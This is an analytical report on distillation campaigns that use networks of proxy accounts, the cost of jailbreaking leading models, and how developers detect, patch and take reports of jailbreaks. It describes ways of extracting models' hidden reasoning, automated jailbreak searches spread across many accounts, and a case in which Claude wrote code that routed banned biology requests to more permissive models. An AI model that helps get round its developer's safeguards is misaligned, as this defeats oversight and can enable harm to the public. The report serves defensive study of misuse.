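The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread their traffic over large networks of fake accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

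Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. MiniMax was reacting to a product launch rather than a ban, but a company that can redirect so much traffic in a day can probably also move it away from blocked accounts quickly. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that some companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks the one in use.

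### What a ban takes away

A ban stops a company from using one account, but the company keeps the answers it has collected, its knowledge of which prompts work, its money and its contacts with resellers. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their safety case by counting the time a misuser needs to get a new account.

Some misusers do not need their own account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters who stole access keys for other companies' AI accounts. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and banning SenseTime's accounts would not have affected those purchases.

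A simple calculation shows when bans reduce the total that a company takes. Suppose it runs *n* accounts at once, each account handles *q* exchanges a day, the developer bans it after *d* days, and a replacement takes *r* days. By the same reasoning as for the exposure share, the company gets

*nq* × *d*/(*d* + *r*)

exchanges a day. If each new account costs *c*, the accounts add *c*/(*qd*) to the price of an exchange.

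The figures below are invented for illustration. The company runs 1,000 accounts for 30 days, each handling 500 exchanges a day, and pays $20 for every new account.

| Ban comes after | Replacement takes | Accounts bought | Exchanges collected | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 1,000 | 15 million | $20,000 |
| 10 days | No time | 3,000 | 15 million | $60,000 |
| 2 days | No time | 15,000 | 15 million | $300,000 |
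| 2 days | 8 days | 3,000 | 3 million | $60,000 |
| 2 hours | No time | 360,000 | 15 million | $7.2 million |

If the company has spare accounts ready, faster bans raise its costs but don't reduce the number of exchanges it collects. An eight-day wait for replacement accounts cuts that number by 80%, but the company could run 5,000 accounts at once and collect 15 million exchanges again, for $300,000. Bans reduce the total only when the company cannot get enough accounts or will not pay for them. With a budget of $100,000, it could collect 5 million exchanges if bans came after two days, but only about 210,000 if they came after two hours.

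A company training a leading model can easily afford $300,000. DeepSeek said training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, a figure the US agencies call misleadingly low because it leaves out the full cost of the data. Accounts costing $7.2 million would have more than doubled that figure. By contrast, a student who writes essays for other people might give up after losing two or three $20 accounts.

Slowing down to avoid attention doesn't necessarily help the company. An account that handles 50 exchanges a day and lasts 20 days yields 1,000 exchanges, the same as one that handles 500 a day and lasts two days.

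### The campaigns after February

Anthropic's September report attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers. The totals it gave are much larger than before:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
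| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Part of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic can only count what it finds. Still, DeepSeek and Moonshot were both collecting answers on a large scale months after Anthropic had exposed them.

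Alibaba's campaign is the clearest case of traffic continuing after a ban. The company used two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, and Alibaba "quickly shifted" to the second. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. In the calculation, *r* was close to zero because the replacement accounts already existed.

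An earlier count suggests the traffic was still growing in the summer. Lawfare describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day. If both counts cover the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. However, Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

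The companies also looked for ways around the protections on Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. This reasoning is especially valuable for training a student model. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the company used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Few individual misusers could search for a bypass so systematically.

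### Finding the organisation behind the accounts

Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts, so that it can act against all of them instead of banning them one by one. This can also help it catch new accounts early. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, so a new account that fits the pattern could be caught on its first day. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for the kinds of request used in distillation, and when it is confident of a match, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts.

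Identity checks make accounts more expensive and slower to replace. If an account shows signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail. It had already tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often. A thief using a genuine customer's key may avoid a ban, because that customer could pass the check.

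Sharing information between companies should help because the same proxy networks serve several customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic passes technical details to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want companies to compare activity across all these services. A campaign that looks small to each provider may be obvious once they combine their records.

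Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving a coded reference to the hidden reasoning and getting Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. Altering earlier parts of a conversation is another common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so with Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

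The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A banned company knows to switch accounts, but slightly worse answers might go unnoticed and spoil its training data. However, a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies report that the companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such measures.

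### A biology platform that came back within days

The same pattern appears in a case with a more direct risk of harm. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Many of them were virologists, some with links to military institutions. The platform hid its users' conversations by routing them through a service that did not store them.

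Anthropic finished its investigation that month. It banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the traffic, and alerted governments and other AI developers. The platform's operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that stored no data.

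Anthropic does not say how long the platform had been running before the classifier blocked the request. If Anthropic took two weeks to find such an operator each time, and the operator took five days to return, the operator would have access about 74% of the time.

The operator's platform had already been sending requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. After the ban, its developers made it send biology requests straight to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic's classifier therefore kept the most sensitive requests away from Claude but could not stop the scientists from getting answers elsewhere. Claude also continued to help edit papers and other material from the chikungunya research. These described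 the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

### Signs that the defences had an effect

Anthropic has published no measurement of how much its defences reduced distillation. The most direct evidence is Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the attempt so unproductive that Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

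The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to approved customers. This may be because a company cannot buy thousands of accounts for a model that requires individual approval.

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, predicted in April that Chinese developers who relied on distillation would struggle as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By November there were some signs of this. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5. But the article also cites new US restrictions on overseas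 data centres as a cause, and nobody has separated the two effects. A forecast from Moonshot, reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), concerns chips rather than bans. The company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

The price of resold access to Claude might be a better indicator of whether bans are making accounts scarce. If they are, proxy services should have to charge more for each exchange.

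### The dispute over how much distillation matters

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and is the only party with full records of their traffic. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In September the US agencies also named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

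The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much a model gained from them.

The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common in other countries. Chinese government documents encourage companies to use it but do not tell them to copy American models.

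A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, even a complete ban would slow these companies only somewhat.

A partial ban might do even less, because Anthropic's research found that distillation could produce large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. For example, a company that needs 3 million exchanges and can get 15 million would still have more than enough if bans halved its total.

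## What it cost to break safeguards in 2025 and 2026, and how developers find out

When Zhipu's employees gave up on copying Claude Fable, they turned to models whose safeguards they judged weaker. The cost of breaking safeguards can vary widely between models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, attacked four leading models in the same way and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates ranging from $58 to more than $14,000.

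If developers learn faster than misusers, prices like these should rise, because each new bypass will take longer to find. Several groups took relevant measurements in 2025 and 2026, but none followed one system through a long series of patches.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. It drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each of the five domains.

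FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in a domain, or about 54 of the 72. To save money, it first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report, gives these results:

| Model | Random attacks that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks that were universal (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
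|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For someone interested only in cyberattacks, the price for Grok 4.5 fell to $24.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. A thousand failures do not prove that every attack of this kind would fail. If one random combination in 1,000 worked, a test of 1,000 combinations would still find nothing 37% of the time.

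Expertise helped a lot against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. If each attempt cost the same, the expert would spend about $5 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting the expert's time. The expert did not tailor these attacks to any model, so someone who did might have found more universal jailbreaks.

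The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively. Cheap automated testing can therefore show developers which weak points an expert is likely to exploit.

FAR.AI's results also show that a narrow patch may achieve little. Its researchers expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation, so they adapted most of the published techniques instead of copying them. New versions of old techniques were often enough to get past the safeguards on Grok and Gemini.

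The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. xAI had evidently improved its protection only for biological weapons.

### What the prices leave out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks from its test. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. A misuser who adapts, the kind that matters most for detect-and-revert, might therefore break the two stronger models for less than $14,000. AI Frontiers reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

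The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build something similar or search by hand. The Cognitive Revolution describes the prices as the cost of API credits, so a misuser who kept losing accounts would also have to pay for replacements.

FAR.AI probably undercounted the jailbreaks. Its researchers checked their automated grader against human judgements of 600 responses and found that it missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failed ones as successes. But the grader did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have produced wrong information.

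Another reason to be careful with the good results is that FAR.AI tests models before release for several developers, including OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore already have fixed the kinds of weakness FAR.AI's testers tend to look for. That would be a success for finding and fixing jailbreaks, but it would make the results less informative about attackers who work differently.

A test by the technology company Cisco in the same month was less favourable. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. The two results are compatible, because a model can give some harmful answers even if no jailbreak works on three-quarters of requests.

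### Results for the models of autumn 2026

Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, has tested newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets harmful help:

| Model | Report date | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
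| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with biological weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, or in 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Google's model was again easier to break than OpenAI's, by a factor of two to four. This gap is smaller than the one for universal jailbreaks, but it does not show that Google has been catching up, because a single break achieves much less than a universal jailbreak.

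Some developers' safeguards are still much easier to break than others. In a contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Attackers also differ in skill. Gray Swan's contest figures include 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, ever broke a model. Most people who try alone may fail, but that protects models less if the successful quarter publish what they find.

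A high price for breaking a model's safeguards also does not show how many harmless requests they block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The clearest sign of developers' progress comes from AISI, which tested the safeguards of two leading systems six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Its experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system, but more than seven hours for the second, because they had to develop a new one.

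That is about 40 times as much work. The testers presumably became more skilled during those six months, which makes the improvement more impressive. AISI credits additional training and monitoring, and greater efforts by developers to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Detect-and-revert therefore seems to have contributed, although AISI does not say how much of the improvement came from fixing jailbreaks.

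Seven hours is still a short search. Suppose an expert misuser could find a new universal jailbreak in one working day, and the developer took five days to detect and fix each one. The exposure share would be 83%. To cut it to 10% without responding faster, the developer would have to make the search last 45 days. At seven hours a day, that is 315 hours, another 45-fold increase in search time.

Few misusers are as skilled as AISI's testers, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer to break safeguards. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break might already be a serious obstacle for novices working alone. But as of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were generally almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

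Progress has also been narrow. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's team (Davies, 2025), describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about half an hour to about five hours.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. He bases his conclusion about investment on AISI's experience working with the developers, not on measurements of what each spent. FAR.AI's results support it, since the two models that withstood attack had safeguards built up over more than a year.

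A developer with weak safeguards can copy methods that already work elsewhere. A new model is not necessarily harder to misuse because it is more capable. AISI points out that it may even be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

### How attackers have improved

Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress during its two years of testing. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that broke two leading classifier systems, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, for a few hundred dollars, using accounts exempt from bans. Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, so NIST wants security tests to keep changing and recommends contests with human attackers.

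Automation lets people buy a search that once depended on rare skill. At $100 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $700. An automated attack that costs less than that can also run many times at once. But someone has to build it first, and AISI's team consists of specialists.

Misusers are also learning to get around safeguards. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks, and mentions Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks. These reports show that misusers are trying, but not how quickly they are improving.

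The ban exemption suggests that developers also have to look for patterns across many requests to defend against automated searches. Such a search typically produces many blocked requests before it finds one that works, and a classifier that judges each request separately does not use this information. OpenAI was working on such detection by June 2026, when its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced stronger protections against repeated misuse after several weeks of attacking and hardening the system.

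Suppose an automated search for a way past the safeguards has 100,000 requests blocked before it succeeds. If they all come from one account, the developer can easily notice and ban it. If the attacker spreads them over 5,000 accounts, each has only 20 blocked requests, and a chemistry student asking harmless questions might have as many. The developer then has to recognise that the accounts are linked, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods and timing.

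This kind of monitoring might alert the developer to each search before it succeeds. Nobody has published a test of how much it would add to the cost of an automated attack on a commercial service.

On this evidence, neither developers nor attackers have a clear lead overall. A few developers have made manual attacks much harder in the domains they care about most, but automation has made some attacks on them cheaper. Other developers have fallen well behind both these developers and the attackers.

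### Moving to a weaker model

A misuser who can't break one model may try another, a response that criminologists call displacement. Suppose Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to break. At FAR.AI's prices, a misuser willing to spend $1,000 could still break Grok 4.5 for $58. If xAI then matched Anthropic, the misuser could break Gemini 3.1 Pro for $278. All four models would be beyond this person's budget only once Google had also improved its safeguards.

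The argument assumes that the weaker model's answers are good enough. If only the best model can help with an attack, fixing that model prevents harm. The misuser may also attract attention or give up while trying one model after another. Displacement therefore reduces the benefit of a patch most when several models have similar abilities.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make this problem harder. People who run such a model on their own computers can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't patch, roll back or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

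A patch to a closed model is less useful when open-weight models are close behind. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a developer takes 30 days to fix a jailbreak of a new closed model, between a seventh and a quarter of that four-to-seven-month lead has passed before the fix arrives.

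A lead of a few months can still be worth protecting. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when misusers can use it. During this time, software companies can use the same ability to find and repair flaws, and governments can prepare. A developer that keeps misusers out for five months may prevent some harm permanently, even if an open-weight model then offers the same help.

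Developers of open-weight models have to act before release. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models and had little effect on their other abilities, but that further training might restore what the developer had left out.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can only fix the jailbreaks it knows about, and outside researchers often have trouble reporting them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS Research, and Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers in August 2026 that they had found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any specific way to report jailbreaks.

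Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on bug bounties to find jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks without its permission, including those it has already fixed. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

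The case for secrecy is much weaker once the developer has fixed the jailbreak. Permanent secrecy also prevents governments and users from learning how often safeguards fail. Anthropic's separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms, including letting participants tell other affected companies.

Other companies offered researchers less support. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. xAI directed people to an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

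xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. Even so, FAR.AI's test nine months later found plenty of others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a written record of a known flaw could help someone prove negligence.

Google says disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the jailbreak, and Google did not acknowledge their report.

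Google is partly right, because some jailbreaks expose weaknesses that take months to correct. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers can block some whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples, and experiments by Peng and colleagues showed that they can. When a fix is slow, developers also have a reason to hear about the problem sooner.

Other researchers have had similar experiences. Futurism reports that when Fire and Rokach warned several developers about a universal jailbreak, some didn't answer and others replied that their bug bounties didn't cover jailbreaks. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most of the companies and can get them to listen. But he and Barton-Cooper write that the companies still dispute how serious a finding is, choose their own deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act.

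Both authors look for jailbreaks professionally, so they have a stake in the matter, but their account of the companies' published terms is easy to check. Other people have also been working on the problem. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, explored how to adapt the methods that software companies use for reporting flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, rate them and notify every affected company at once. The companies would then have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same centre, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

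Such an organisation would also reduce displacement. If a jailbreak worked on three companies' models and only one company heard about it, the people using it could move to the other two companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share this kind of information. The group has also proposed a common severity scale, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

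### Published times to fix

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly companies respond. The published figures are few, and they measure different things:

| Developer and date | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 1 to 10 days | Its estimate for adjusting classifiers after learning of a jailbreak, if no new kind of defence is necessary |
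| Anthropic, February 2026 | No figure | Reported jailbreaks, which took longer to fix than it had hoped |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 19 days | From the order to withdraw Fable 5 until its return with an improved classifier |
| Sangfor, 2026 | 16 to 24 hours | Updating a classifier after staff confirm a new threat |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 7 days | From an outside tester's report to an updated version, before release |

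The OpenAI figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested an early version of the model with its separate classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, one of which refused every request in that test. The model had already refused these requests when its full safeguards were on, so users would have been exposed to this weakness only if the classifiers also failed.

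None of these times includes the period before the developer knew about the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and the time to fix them. To calculate an exposure share, developers would also have to search their records for the earliest use of each jailbreak and publish that date.

Outsiders could measure part of this. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that SecureBio now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November, most models' scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. If SecureBio or another trusted tester also reran reported jailbreaks every day, it could see when each one stopped working, even if the developer never announced a fix.
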